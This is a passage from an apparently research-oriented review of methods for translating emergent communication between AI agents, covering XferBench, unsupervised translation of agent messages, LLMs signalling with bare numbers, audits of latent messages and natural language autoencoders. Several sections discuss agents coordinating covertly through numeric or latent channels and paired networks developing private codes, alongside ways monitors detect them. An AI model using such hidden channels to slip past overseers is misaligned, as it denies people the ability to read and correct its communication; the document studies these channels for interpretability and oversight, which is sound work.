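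Shuffling the symbols removed any meaning that depended on their order, yet the model kept about 80% of the benefit for Romanian and 90% for Hebrew, so most of the benefit must come from simpler regularities, such as which symbols are common and which occur together. Balanced brackets, which have no meaning, also helped the model.

*XferBench* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2024) turned corpus transfer into a standard test. It requires only a file of messages, whereas rating a language by translation requires pictures with captions. XferBench first trains a small language model on 15 million symbols of the emergent language. It then resets the layers that store what the model has learned about individual symbols, trains the model on two million tokens of a human language, and measures how well it predicts new text. The final score is the average over ten human languages.

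Human languages did best and random symbols did worst, even worse than no pretraining. Most emergent languages scored about the same as balanced brackets. One of them came from agents that rebuilt only 0.014% of objects correctly, yet it scored close to a language whose agents succeeded more than 95% of the time. Boldt and Mortensen point out that a perfectly compositional language can do badly. If all objects are equally common, its symbols are too, so a log of language A would look much like random symbols.

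XferBench scores predicted how well a model learned to translate English into French, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.84 in magnitude, so they are useful to anyone who wants training data. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) searches for game settings that improve the score. But the test doesn't take into account what the messages describe, so a language with a good score may be no easier to translate.

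### Translating without pairs

Most emergent languages have no parallel data, so Levy and colleagues used unsupervised neural machine translation (UNMT), with agents' messages and English captions as the two separate bodies of text. As far as they know, no one had tried this on an emergent language before. Their system comes from *Reusing a Pretrained Language Model on Languages with Limited Corpora* (Chronopoulou, Stojanovski and Fraser, 2020), which introduced it for human languages with little available text. The system learns in four steps.

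1. A network learns English by guessing hidden words in a large amount of English text.
2. The researchers add the agents' symbols to its vocabulary, and the network practises the same exercise on messages and captions. Both languages now pass through the same internal layers.
3. For denoising, a program drops, blanks out and shuffles some of the words in a caption or symbols in a message, and the network learns to restore the original. This teaches it to write well-formed text in either language.
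4. For back-translation, the network translates a caption into a message as well as it can, then learns to recover the caption from that message. It does the same in the other direction, starting from real messages. As its translations improve, so do the examples it learns from.

None of these steps gives the network matched pairs of captions and messages. The network can also recover a caption without having translated it correctly. If it turned "sheep" into the agents' word for cows, and turned that word back into "sheep", it would still recover every caption. Denamganaï's proof about networks that describe and rebuild activations relies on the same weakness. That paper also cites an experiment in which researchers deliberately started one such pair of networks with implausible descriptions. The pair rebuilt activations almost as well as a normal pair, although only about a tenth as many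 of its claims were plausible.

The network can still learn the right translation from statistics, without paired messages and captions. If sheep appear in 2% of the photographs and cows in 3%, messages about each animal should be about as common as captions about it. Levy and colleagues' data are close to ideal for this because the captions describe photographs from the same collection the agents saw, so the messages and captions cover the same scenes in roughly the same proportions.

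### Four games with the same photographs

Levy and colleagues trained agents on about 117,000 MS-COCO photographs. The sender saw the target and sent six symbols from an alphabet of 64, followed by a symbol that marked the end. The receiver had to find the target among ten photographs. There were four versions of the game, which differed only in how the researchers chose the nine distractors. If the target was a giraffe, the distractors could be:

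- Random: any photographs, such as one of a fire hydrant.
- Inter-category: photographs from nine other categories. Some could still overlap with the target, such as a zebra with a giraffe beside it.
- Supercategory: photographs from the same broad group, such as a cow.
- Category: other photographs with giraffes in them.

The researchers trained five pairs of agents per version and translated three of the resulting languages.

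| Game | Accuracy | Vocabulary used | Message entropy | BLEU | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% | 68% | 7.8 | 6.85 | 0.183 |
| Inter-category | 78% | 66% | 7.7 | 9.21 | 0.191 |
| Supercategory | 77% | 73% | 9.3 | 6.08 | 0.176 |
| Category | 71% | 56% | 6.8 | 7.41 | 0.180 |
| Untrained agents | 14% | 100% | 14.3 | 0.07 | 0.151 |

### What the translation scores measure

BLEU compares a translation with a human caption. It calculates what share of the translation's words also occur in the caption, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. The score, from 0 to 100, is the geometric mean of these four shares, with a penalty if the translation is too short. Levy and colleagues compared each translation with all five captions of the photograph and kept the best score.

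One of their examples shows how little BLEU has to do with getting the facts right. The caption was "A dog laying on a bed with a stuffed animal", and the translation was "A child sitting on a bed with a stuffed animal". Ignoring punctuation, the score is

(8/10 × 6/9 × 5/8 × 4/7)^¼ = 0.66,

or 66 out of 100. This is seven times the best average in the table, although the translation turns a dog into a child.

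The other measures that rely on captions share this weakness. METEOR, which counts synonyms and different forms of a word as matches, was also highest for the Inter-category game, at 0.310 against 0.115 for untrained agents. BERTScore compares words by the vectors a language model assigns them. It ranged only from 0.729 to 0.734 across the four games, so it hardly distinguishes between them.

CLIP is a network that turns pictures and sentences into vectors. The CLIP score measures how closely the vectors for a photograph and the translated message about it point in the same direction, without using captions. Human captions scored 0.29 and translations of untrained agents' messages scored 0.151. Translations from the best game scored 0.191, which closed 29% of that gap, and those from the worst game closed 18%. The standard errors were about 0.02, more than the difference between the best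 and worst games, so the CLIP scores don't show that any game's languages were easier to translate than another's.

Using untrained agents as the baseline may make the translations look better than they are. Levy and colleagues also measured the share of word sequences in the translations that never occurred in the training captions. It was 100% for untrained agents, which suggests that the translator was not writing normal captions. A program that ignored the messages and wrote ordinary captions at random would get a higher BLEU score than the untrained agents' 0.07, because many captions share phrases such as "a man on a".

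A fairer comparison would shuffle the trained agents' messages across photographs, so that each translation is scored against the wrong picture. This would take little extra work, because UNMT trains without paired data and shuffling would change only the test. If BLEU stayed near 9, the translator would merely have learned to write captions. A sharp fall would show that the translator was getting information about the pictures from the messages. Neither the paper nor its appendices include this test.

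### The comparison with Chinese

To judge how well UNMT translates a real language, Levy and colleagues used the same system to translate Chinese captions into English. It scored a BLEU of 5.65, lower than for any of the four games. But the system had only 30,000 Chinese captions to learn from, far fewer than it needs, so the result doesn't show that emergent languages are easier to translate than Chinese. When Chronopoulou and colleagues translated German into English, BLEU was 10.7 with 50,000 German sentences and 22.6 with 500,000. The agents, by contrast, could supply a message for every photograph, and they used only 64 symbols.

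The Chinese translations were often wrong. In one of the paper's two examples, the translator turned a caption about two zebras into "A herd of elephants walking across a lush green field". A translator that scores 5.65 can therefore mistake the main subject of a picture. Chinese scored 0.74 on BERTScore, slightly better than the emergent languages. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that the shortage of Chinese captions may explain the result, but they still treat the similar scores as a reason to trust the method.

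### Why harder games did not make languages easier to translate

The hardest game, Category, had the second-highest BLEU score, and the next hardest, Supercategory, had the lowest. Levy and colleagues had expected harder games to force agents to send more detailed messages, which would be easier to translate.

They suggest that agents in the Category game gained nothing by naming the object, since every candidate contained it, and so relied on low-level features such as angle, background and size. Describing these features takes few symbols, which would explain why the agents used the smallest share of their vocabulary. It would not explain the second-highest BLEU score, because captions seldom mention such features. The rules of the game may explain that score. Two photographs belong to the same category if both contain the same kind of object, so a picture of a tennis match and a picture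 of someone cooking can both count as pictures of a person. Agents could often tell such pictures apart by describing the scene, as captions do.

In the Supercategory game, the agents produced the most varied messages. Levy and colleagues conclude that variety makes a language harder to translate. But more variety also leaves the translator with fewer examples of each message. The low translation score may mean that this language needs more data, even if its messages contain more information about the pictures.

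The results for translating English into agents' messages support the same conclusion, with BLEU scores of 39 for the Category game and 15 for the Supercategory game. All five sample messages from the Category game end with symbol 53 at least three times in a row, so a translator can match much of a message by repeating that symbol.

With three languages per game, small differences between games mean little. The Inter-category game's lead is about three times its standard error, but the difference between the Category and Random games is no larger than its standard error. The researchers also chose the alphabet size and message length by trying many settings and keeping those with the best results.

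They then compared translation scores with measures of structure. Languages with high adjusted mutual information, meaning that whole messages closely match object categories, tended to have higher BLEU and METEOR scores. Languages with high posdis and bosdis tended to score lower. Levy and colleagues propose that a language with one attribute per symbol is harder to translate because it conveys more detail. A simpler explanation is that captions name the main objects in a picture, so a language whose messages sort pictures by object will match captions well, whatever its individual symbols mean. If these correlations cover only the translated languages, they are based on just 12 languages from four different games, and differences between the games could produce the whole pattern.

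### Why the seeds disagree

The researchers also tested three languages from the same game on the same photographs. Within each language, photographs whose translations scored well on BLEU tended to score well on the other caption-based measures too. Between languages, the correlations were close to zero, so a photograph with a good translation from one language was no more likely than others to have a good translation from another.

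Levy and colleagues take this to mean that every training run creates its own language. If so, a translator, like a dictionary, will work for only one seed. Training a new translator took about 48 hours, on top of the 24 hours spent training the agents. A result from one seed is also weak evidence of how well the method will work on another.

The result is also odd because some photographs, such as one of a single zebra on grass, should be easy to translate from any language. If the translators had reliably captured the main subject, these photographs would have scored well each time and produced a positive correlation. Each language may have specific messages for some scenes and vague ones for others, with the scenes differing from seed to seed. Alternatively, many of the good scores may be lucky matches between a stock caption and a photograph. Scores for shuffled messages would help to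 distinguish between these explanations.

### Few messages, long sentences

Six symbols from an alphabet of 64 allow about 69 billion messages, but the agents used very few of them. Message entropy was 6.8 in the Category game and 9.3 in the Supercategory game. These values must be in bits, because the 14.3 given for untrained agents would exceed the maximum possible for 117,000 photographs if it were in nats. The messages were as varied as 110 equally common ones in the Category game and about 620 in the Supercategory game. Singling out one photograph would take 16.8 bits.

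The agents also mostly reused messages from training. Only 0.8% to 6.9% of their messages about test photographs were new, so the results give little idea of how well the translator would handle a new combination of symbols.

A translation can't contain more information about a photograph than the message did. If the translator always chooses the most probable next word, it gives every photograph with the same message the same caption. The translator learned from captions averaging 10.5 words and writes sentences of about that length, so it has to add details when the message conveys too little to fill them. For a photograph of a laptop and another monitor on a table, the translation mentioned a laptop and a mouse, but the photograph showed no mouse. Levy and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of caption lengths in training.

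The other examples contain similar errors. A red and white bus became blue and white, a truck became a bus, and women on a tennis court and in a kitchen became men. These examples all come from the 1,000 translations with the highest BLEU scores, so typical translations are presumably worse. Two of the messages differ only in their second symbol, which is 43 in one and 58 in the other. One translation describes a skateboarder jumping on a ramp, while the other describes a person in a blue shirt with a phone. A single symbol can distinguish two kinds of scene, but it is unlikely to also convey details such as the ramp and the colour of the shirt.

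Denamganaï measured a similar gap between gist and detail in descriptions of language-model activations. A program used each description to pick the right account of a conversation, and its choices were scored on a scale where 0% matched a shuffled baseline and 100% was perfect. One model's descriptions scored 58–74% when the wrong accounts came from other conversations, but about 18% when the wrong accounts differed from the true one in only a claim or two. After Denamganaï paraphrased the true account in this second test, the descriptions gave no significant gain.

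To tell which details of a translation come from the message and which the translation model added, an investigator can collect all the photographs that prompted the same message. If nearly all of them show a bus but only a third show a blue one, the translation should include "bus" but not "blue". This method can check a UNMT translation only where some records show which photograph prompted which message.

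### When unpaired text could be enough

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, asked when translation without pairs is possible in principle. They had sperm whales in mind. They define a correct translation as what someone fluent in both languages would say. The learner has m messages, x₁ to xₘ, and a prior ρ, which is a model of how plausible any English text would be as a translation. It then chooses the translator f with the highest value of

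ρ(f(x₁)) × ρ(f(x₂)) × … × ρ(f(xₘ)).

Language A, for example, can be translated symbol by symbol in eight ways, with one position for colour and the other for shape. If the four objects are equally common, all eight produce equally plausible English, and the learner has a one-in-eight chance of choosing the right one. Now suppose that blue squares don't exist and the prior reflects this. Only the messages 13, 14 and 23 occur, so the learner can rule out any translator that turns one of them into "blue square". That leaves two of the eight, the correct one and one that reads 1 as circle, 2 as square, 3 as red and 4 as blue. If the learner also had to consider translators that give each whole message an unrelated meaning, six would remain.

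Goldwasser and colleagues call such shared gaps "common nonsense". In a model based on them, they prove that with 99% probability the share of wrong translations is at most a constant times

ln|Θ| / (α × min(m, |T|)),

where |Θ| is the number of translators the learner has to consider, α is the fraction of texts that are nonsense in both languages, and |T| is a measure of how many different texts the source language has. A richer language is therefore easier to translate, as long as the translator itself stays simple, because every additional text is another chance to catch a wrong translator producing nonsense.

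Their other model has sentences that state relations, such as which animal eats which. Here the limit on errors is a constant times

log n / (α²d) + (1/α) × √(r log n / m),

where n is the number of words in the target language, r the number in the source language, d the average number of relations per word, and α now measures how far the two languages agree about the relations. More messages reduce only the second term. The first falls only if the languages express more relations per word or agree about more of them.

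The games that Levy and colleagues used meet some of the theory's conditions. They provide plenty of data and, if the messages name objects and scenes, unusually good common ground, because the captions describe the same photographs. Animal researchers lack this advantage. *Proposal*, a plan for deciphering the electrical signals of fish, suggests compensating with signals from simulated agents that live in conditions similar to those of the fish.

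Investigators can also improve the prior by describing the situation to a language model. In a test with GPT-3, "I just ate a giant cheeseburger" was 13 times as probable as the same sentence about a giant squid. After the words "A sperm whale said:", the squid sentence was more than 5,000 times as probable as the cheeseburger one. Describing the agents' game might similarly help translate their messages.

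Other conditions are more doubtful. The prior must give every correct translation some probability. If a message means "green area in the lower half", a model trained on captions will give that translation a very low probability and a wrong one about sheep a higher probability. The main results also assume that different messages have different translations, which is false when two messages are synonyms. Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a version that drops this assumption and instead balances how plausible a translation is against how well one can recover the original message from it. If plausibility has too much weight, the translator that scores best under this version translates every message as "Hello".

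The languages may also be too simple. In a long text, a wrong translation eventually leads to contradictions. A translator that consistently turned "reef" into "ocean basin", for example, would at some point put sea turtles in deep water. A six-symbol message about a single photograph contains few such clues. If the messages are holistic, the translator has to be a table with a separate entry for each one. ln|Θ| then grows at least as fast as |T|, and the formula no longer guarantees anything.

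Even when the conditions hold, the theory shows only that the data are sufficient to identify the right translator, not that a practical method will find it. Goldwasser and colleagues tested the theory by trying every candidate translator, and their languages for the model of relations had at most ten words. Back-translation does not try every candidate and can settle on a wrong one.

They consider millions of fluent and consistent translations a good sign, but admit that translations can match the prior almost perfectly and still be wrong. Two beings could talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural. Levy and colleagues propose translating messages into English and back and letting the receiver judge the result, a test that doesn't depend on how natural the English sounds.

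## Reading signals between language-model agents

Language models share English with the people who study them, so an investigator can usually start by reading their messages instead of building a dictionary. But because the messages are readable, private conventions are easy to miss. The Hanabi agents gave the hint "red" a second meaning, and two language models could do the same with any phrase. An investigator can check for this by paraphrasing a message before the receiver gets it. If the receiver then acts differently although the stated meaning is the same, its behavior depends on something in the wording.

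Agents can also exchange bare numbers or latent messages, which are much harder to read. Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond the Transcript* that, in a controlled setting, monitoring can detect agents that use such channels to coordinate in secret.

### Games played with bare numbers

In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) studied what language models do when they can send each other only numbers. Two copies of a model played one of four games in which each player either cooperates or defects. In Stag Hunt, for example, both players get 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, but if only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3. The other games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, Snowdrift and Harmony, which differ in how much they reward defection.

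Before choosing, each agent sent ten numbers of up to three digits, in decimal or hexadecimal notation. The prompt called the sequence a message but gave the numbers no meaning. The second agent saw the first agent's numbers before writing its own, and both saw the whole exchange before acting. The prompt also told each agent to be either cooperative or selfish.

In the comparison runs, the agents wrote in English, stayed silent, produced random numbers with no mention of a message, or saw numbers from a random number generator. Four models (GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3) played 26,880 games in total, each lasting one or ten rounds.

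To look for signalling, the researchers calculated the entropy of the numbers and divided it by the maximum possible for that many different numbers, so a value of 1 means all were equally common. GPT-4o's decimal messages in one-round games scored between 0.39 and 0.50, compared with about 0.96 when the model had to produce random numbers and 0.98 for the generator. But low entropy does not prove that there is a signal, since every model also scored below the generator when it only had to produce random numbers.

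In one-round games with decimal messages, each model's five most common numbers made up 65–100% of what it sent, and the most common one usually came from the payoff table. In Snowdrift, GPT-4o's most frequent exchange was ten 3s from the cooperative agent and ten 5s from the selfish one. Mutual cooperation pays 3 in this game, and defecting against a cooperator pays 5.

Results from Stag Hunt count against translating these messages as "let's cooperate" and "I'm going to defect". The equivalent exchange there was ten 4s and ten 3s, and the cooperative agent cooperated after nine of these exchanges and defected after the other nine. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, one agent sent the first ten Fibonacci numbers, and the other replied with the same series, starting two places further along. The second agent had clearly processed the message, but its reply gave no sign that it was about to defect.

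Buscemi and colleagues published a first version of the study in January 2026, with results for GPT-4o only. That version lists Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs for Snowdrift, so the later version is the better source for that game.

### Did the other agent respond?

To test for listening, Buscemi and colleagues took the most frequent number in each message and calculated its mutual information with the receiver's action. They shuffled the messages between games to see how high the mutual information would be by chance. They did this separately for each combination of model, game, personalities and notation, excluding combinations with too few examples or actions that never varied. The table shows how many combinations had a statistically significant link.

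| Source of the numbers | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Model, told to send a message | 21 of 60 | 29 of 69 |
| Model, told to produce random numbers | 23 of 57 | 12 of 63 |
| Random number generator | 0 of 53 | 3 of 61 |

Chance alone would produce about three positive results in each cell. The researchers conclude that receivers are sensitive to model-generated numbers. They argue that one-round games provide the cleanest evidence because only the received message varies between runs.

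That argument doesn't account for the fact that each agent also sees its own message, and that the second message often builds on the first. An agent that simply acts in line with its own numbers could therefore appear to be responding to its partner's.

Second, the test pools both agents' actions, and the published algorithm appears to shuffle messages between the two roles. Suppose that in a mixed pair the cooperative agent always sends 3s and cooperates, while the selfish agent always sends 5s and defects. The agent receiving 5s then always cooperates and the agent receiving 3s always defects, so the mutual information is a full bit even though neither agent responds to the other's messages. In one-round games, Mistral Large's agents did almost always act according to their assigned personalities. The random number generator does not control for this, because its numbers do not depend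 on personality.

This problem might also explain why the models' supposedly random numbers produced as many positive results as their deliberate messages did. Analysing each role separately would solve it, and replacing the partner's numbers while keeping everything else fixed would solve both problems.

The effect on cooperation differed between models. In the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, two selfish copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 53% of the time with decimal messages but only 2% of the time with English ones. English also reduced cooperation between selfish DeepSeek-V3 agents, to 33% from an average of 74% in the other conditions. Two cooperative copies of Mistral Large cooperated 59% of the time when they saw numbers from the generator, compared with 95% in the other conditions. Seeing a message can evidently change an agent's behaviour even when the message is noise.

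Buscemi and colleagues do not claim to have found a translatable code. They told the agents to send messages, so the study does not show whether language models would start signaling with numbers unprompted.

### Replacing one message and nothing else

Zhang and Emu's audit of latent messages separates the effect of a message's content from the effect of receiving any message. Because they cannot test every possible vector, they measure the causal influence of communication (CIC) with messages that the same sender produced for other problems. They replace the original message with one of these at the point where it would enter the receiver, and keep the receiver's prompt, weights and settings unchanged.

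Let P be the receiver's probabilities for its next token after the original message, and Q its probabilities after the replacement. Zhang and Emu compare them by the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P ‖ M) + ½ D(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q)/2

and D is the KL divergence. This is exactly what the earlier formula for CIC gives for two messages with a weight of ½ each. The equal weights also avoid the misleading zero that CIC can give when a sender is perfectly consistent.

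The same replacements split a message's total effect on accuracy into two parts, the effect of a message about some other problem and whatever the right message adds. Zhang and Emu tested two sizes of Qwen3 on arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) and competition mathematics (MATH-500). The figures are in percentage points.

| Model and problems | Total effect | Effect of a message about another problem | Added by the right message |
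|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | −1.0 | −6.2 | +5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | +1.7 | +4.0 | −2.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | +15.0 | +8.3 | +6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | +10.0 | +8.1 | +1.9 |

In the first row, the receiver used the content of the message, and this made up for most of the harm done by getting a message at all. This is why the total effect is small. In the last row, most of the benefit remained when the message was about a different problem. The samples were small (40 to 100 problems), and the 1.9 is not clearly different from zero.

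Zhang and Emu also let the receiver write a message to itself using the same amount of computation. For the smaller model on GSM8K, the sender's message was no better than the receiver's own, so a second agent may have been unnecessary even though the content was useful. Large shifts in next-token probabilities did not reliably accompany better answers, so an investigator should measure both.

A more targeted replacement can show what a message is about. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* tests this by changing one fact that the sender knows and passing the new message to a receiver whose own information stays the same. With a small model, the receiver changed its answer in 89% of cases, and in 73% it gave the answer that matched the new fact. With a larger model and a different task, it gave the matching answer every time. This shows that the vectors carried the fact,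 without anyone having to translate them. But the investigator has to know which fact to change. These channels were also trained with supervision to carry such information, so the code was not emergent.

Simply inspecting a latent channel gives weaker evidence. *HyLaT* (2026) reports that agents attend heavily to each other's latent messages, but acknowledges that attention patterns are not causal explanations.

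### Turning activations into text

An investigator who doesn't know what to look for needs something closer to a translation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes sparse autoencoders, which express an activation as a weighted sum of vectors from a learned dictionary. Once the dictionary is learned, someone names each vector by inspecting the cases where it is active. Activation oracles are language models that answer questions about another model's activations, after training on examples with known answers.

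Natural language autoencoders, the paired networks in Denamganaï's proof, write free-form English and do not need known answers for most of their training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) builds them from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, describes the model's activations, and the other, the reconstructor, rebuilds the activations from those descriptions.

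1. Record the model's activations at one layer, about two-thirds of the way through, as it reads ordinary text.
2. Have another language model summarise the text up to each recorded point. Train the verbaliser to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. Without this preparation, the verbaliser writes nonsense.
3. Insert an activation h into the verbaliser's prompt, in the place where the vector for a word would normally go, and let it write a description.
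4. Give the reconstructor only the description, from which it produces an estimate ĥ.
5. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖², and reward the verbaliser for descriptions that keep this distance small. A further penalty helps keep the text readable.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with new activations.

The researchers score the result by the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

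where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The score was typically 0.3–0.4 after step 2 and reached 0.6–0.8 by the end of training.

The descriptions became more informative during training, but the share of false claims stayed about the same. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a particular chronicle that the text never mentioned. Broad themes were more often right than details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading the descriptions for themes.

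These errors matter when a reader has to rule out false accounts that are close to the truth. Denamganaï tested a language model as a judge of such accounts, measuring its scores above a shuffled baseline, where 100% is perfect. The judge scored only 12% with descriptions of one model's activations and about 25% with descriptions of another's. It scored 92–100% with the transcript of the conversation, 19% with answers from an activation oracle, and at most 7% with the logit lens, which lists the words an activation most strongly predicts.

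Activation oracles can also give answers too generic to check. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which this was true of about half of the free-text answers. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out that a concept can be present in an activation without the oracle putting it into words, so an investigator cannot conclude that a message lacks some information just because the oracle doesn't mention it.

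Since the verbaliser and the reconstructor train together, they could also develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text. Denamganaï replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained with the verbaliser. This made no significant difference for one of two autoencoders, but for the other, the original reconstructor did better with the descriptions than the replacement did, which suggests that the pair had some private conventions.

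A verbaliser can also score well by copying the original text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a version that received twelve neighbouring activations at once. On average, its descriptions repeated 11.2 consecutive tokens of the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor given only the last twelve tokens of the text, with no description, reached an FVE of 0.64, while the full system scored about 0.8. Much of a high score may therefore come from quoting the model's input rather than describing how the model processed it.

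### From one model to two agents

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their method within single models, not on messages between agents. Likewise, *Activation Oracles* (2025) applied each oracle only to the model whose activations it was trained on, or to fine-tuned versions of that model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders work with little loss on lightly fine-tuned versions of the model they were trained on, so one autoencoder might work for several agents built on the same model.

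The format of the messages may be a bigger obstacle. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), agents send hidden states from the last layer, and a trained adapter converts them before the receiver uses them. An autoencoder trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model was not trained on such vectors, and one that takes single activations as input cannot process a message sent as a key-value cache. Training a new autoencoder on recorded messages would be safest.

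An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggests how to test whether a receiver acts on the content that a description attributes to a message. A model was asked for an odd number but told in its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward, and it nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation, converted the original and edited descriptions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. An investigator could edit the description of a latent message in the same way, send the altered vector, and check whether the receiver's behavior matches the new description.

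### When the observer sees only part of the situation

An outsider may not be able to see the activations of agents operating in the real world, or even what the agents observed. *Decoding Communications with Partial Information* (Cope and McBurney, 2025) considers an observer who has only the messages and the actions that followed them. In the paper's task, a speaker sees which square of a grid is the goal and sends one message. The listener sees only the message and its own position, and has to walk to the goal.

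If the observer knows the rules and the listener always takes a shortest route, the actions limit where the goal can be. Suppose the listener moves right, right and up on a four-by-four grid after a certain message. It must have started in one of the two left-hand columns and below the top row, so the goal is one of six squares. If the listener goes down, down and right after the same message in another episode, only two of the six remain. If it moves just one square left after that message in a third episode, only one remains.

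This works only if the message always stands for the same goal. If it meant a direction instead, it would be sent for different goals, and eventually no single square would fit every episode. The observer also needs to know which routes the listener might choose, since several routes often have the same length.

Listing every possibility becomes impractical in larger tasks, so Cope and McBurney trained a network to guess the goal from the message alone, and the listener's starting position from the message and the actions. The network then simulates the game and adjusts its guesses until the simulated listener acts like the real one. On a grid of 25 squares, it identified 12 goals correctly, guessed a square one step away for another 12, and guessed a square within two steps for the last. It had therefore learned roughly what every message meant without seeing a goal. But it settled on one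 answer for each goal, so averaging its guesses over more episodes would not correct the wrong ones.

The test was favourable in several ways. The researchers themselves assigned one message to each goal, and the simulated listener followed the same policy as the real one. The speaker and listener shared no observations, so no message could depend on shared context.

Language-model agents are unlikely to meet these conditions. The method relies on agents that act rationally towards a known goal, but in Stag Hunt, GPT-4o's cooperative agent was equally likely to cooperate or defect after the same exchange of numbers. An observer with only those messages and actions could not have worked out what the numbers meant, if they meant anything.

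## Checking whether a translation is right

A wrong translation can be fluent, consistent and plausible, and nobody has a correct translation of an emergent language to compare it with. An investigator can still work out what else should be true if the translation is right, and test that. The table lists five such tests, roughly from weakest to strongest. A good translation should pass all five, because a stronger test can miss errors that a weaker one catches.

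| Test | What passing shows | An error that can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Translations fit their situations better than translations of shuffled messages do | The English depends on the messages | The translation is right only about the general topic |
| A reader of the translation can pick out the sender's situation in new cases | The English is specific | The English describes something that merely accompanies what the agents signal |
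| The translation predicts the receiver's response, even to altered messages | The receiver acts on what the English describes | The translation leaves something out |
| The receiver still succeeds after a message goes into English and back | The English contains what the receiver needs | The two translators share a private code |
| A person can replace either agent | People can use the translation | The translation is wrong about things the task doesn't require |

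### A translator that ignores the message

Suppose a collection of photographs has only four different captions, and a translator writes the most common one, "a man sitting on a bench", for every message.

| Caption | Share of photographs | Translator's words found in the caption |
|---|---|---|
| a man sitting on a bench | 40% | 6 of 6 |
| a man sitting on a horse | 20% | 5 of 6 |
| a dog sitting on a bench | 20% | 5 of 6 |
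| a cat lying on a bed | 20% | 3 of 6 |

On average, 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × (5/6 + 5/6 + 3/6) = 83% of the words produced by the translator that ignores the messages are in the right caption. Another translator reads every message correctly but phrases its answers differently, as in "the man is on the bench". Only "man", "on" and "bench" match, so it scores 50%. The translator that ignores the messages therefore scores much higher on word overlap than the one that reads them correctly.

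To expose it, the investigator deals the messages out again at random among the photographs and repeats the translation. The translator that ignores the messages still scores 83%. The other drops to 31%, because "on" always matches but the subject and the object each match only 44% of the time. A formula that Denamganaï uses for descriptions of activations puts such results on a common scale:

gain = (score − shuffled score) / (1 − shuffled score).

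The gain is 0 for the translator that ignores the messages and (0.50 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31) = 27% for the one that reads them.

In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) re-examined a system meant to turn EEG recordings (electrical signals from the scalp) into the text that people were reading at the time. Its word-overlap score was 39.31 with real recordings and 39.34 with random noise. The evaluation gave the system the correct previous word at every step (teacher-forcing), so it could guess many words without using the signal. Without teacher-forcing, it scored 13.7 with recordings and 13.9 with noise, and its sentences often began "He was", whatever the person had read. For one film review, it wrote "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946." However, one of the three language models that Jo and colleagues tried scored about a point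 higher with recordings than with noise, so a little information may have got through. According to *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026), several well-known systems still need teacher-forcing to get meaningful scores.

A small gain over the shuffled score could be luck. *RAG-based EEG-to-Text Translation Using Deep Learning and LLMs* (2026) compares the real and shuffled results for each sentence with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the paired differences, and corrects for repeating the test on several people. An investigator could do the same with photographs in place of sentences and seeds in place of people. The paper also scrambles each signal internally. Doing this to agents' messages would be a mistake, because a translator may produce nonsense from a string of symbols unlike any it has seen, which would make the real translations look better than they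 are. The investigator should swap whole messages instead.

Shuffling can help even without a record of what the messages were about. *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) proposes translating a conversation one turn at a time, then asking a language model whether the translated turns make more sense in their original order or in a random order. The translator's score is how often the model picks the original order. If the translator invents each turn, that order should make no more sense than any other, and the score will be about 50%. The paper tests this on 15 language models that translated Wikipedia articles from ten languages with little available text. The scores had a correlation of 0.96 with scores based on the English versions of the articles when compared across the 15 models, but only 0.54 for individual articles.

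This method can overrate a bad translator or underrate a good one. If every turn began with a rising number, a translator that translated only the numbers could get a perfect score. A perfect translator would score 50% if the turns were unrelated, as they are in the photograph game. The method therefore suits agents that hold conversations.

### Predicting what the sender saw

A translator that can only tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones will easily beat its shuffled score. To test whether translations are more specific than that, an investigator can show a reader one translation and several situations, and ask which one prompted the message. The situations should be new to the translator. Some of the wrong options should differ from the right one in only one detail, because descriptions that identify a general topic often leave the details unclear.

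A program can stand in for the reader, as the model human did in *Translating Neuralese*, but it needs testing too. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) removes the evidence a judge needs and checks whether it still answers yes. It also inserts single errors and checks whether the judge detects them without changing its other verdicts. The order of the options can also affect the judge's choice. When Denamganaï showed a small language model two true accounts of a conversation, it gave the one listed first an average probability of 0.69, and it picked the same account in both orders only 28% of the time.

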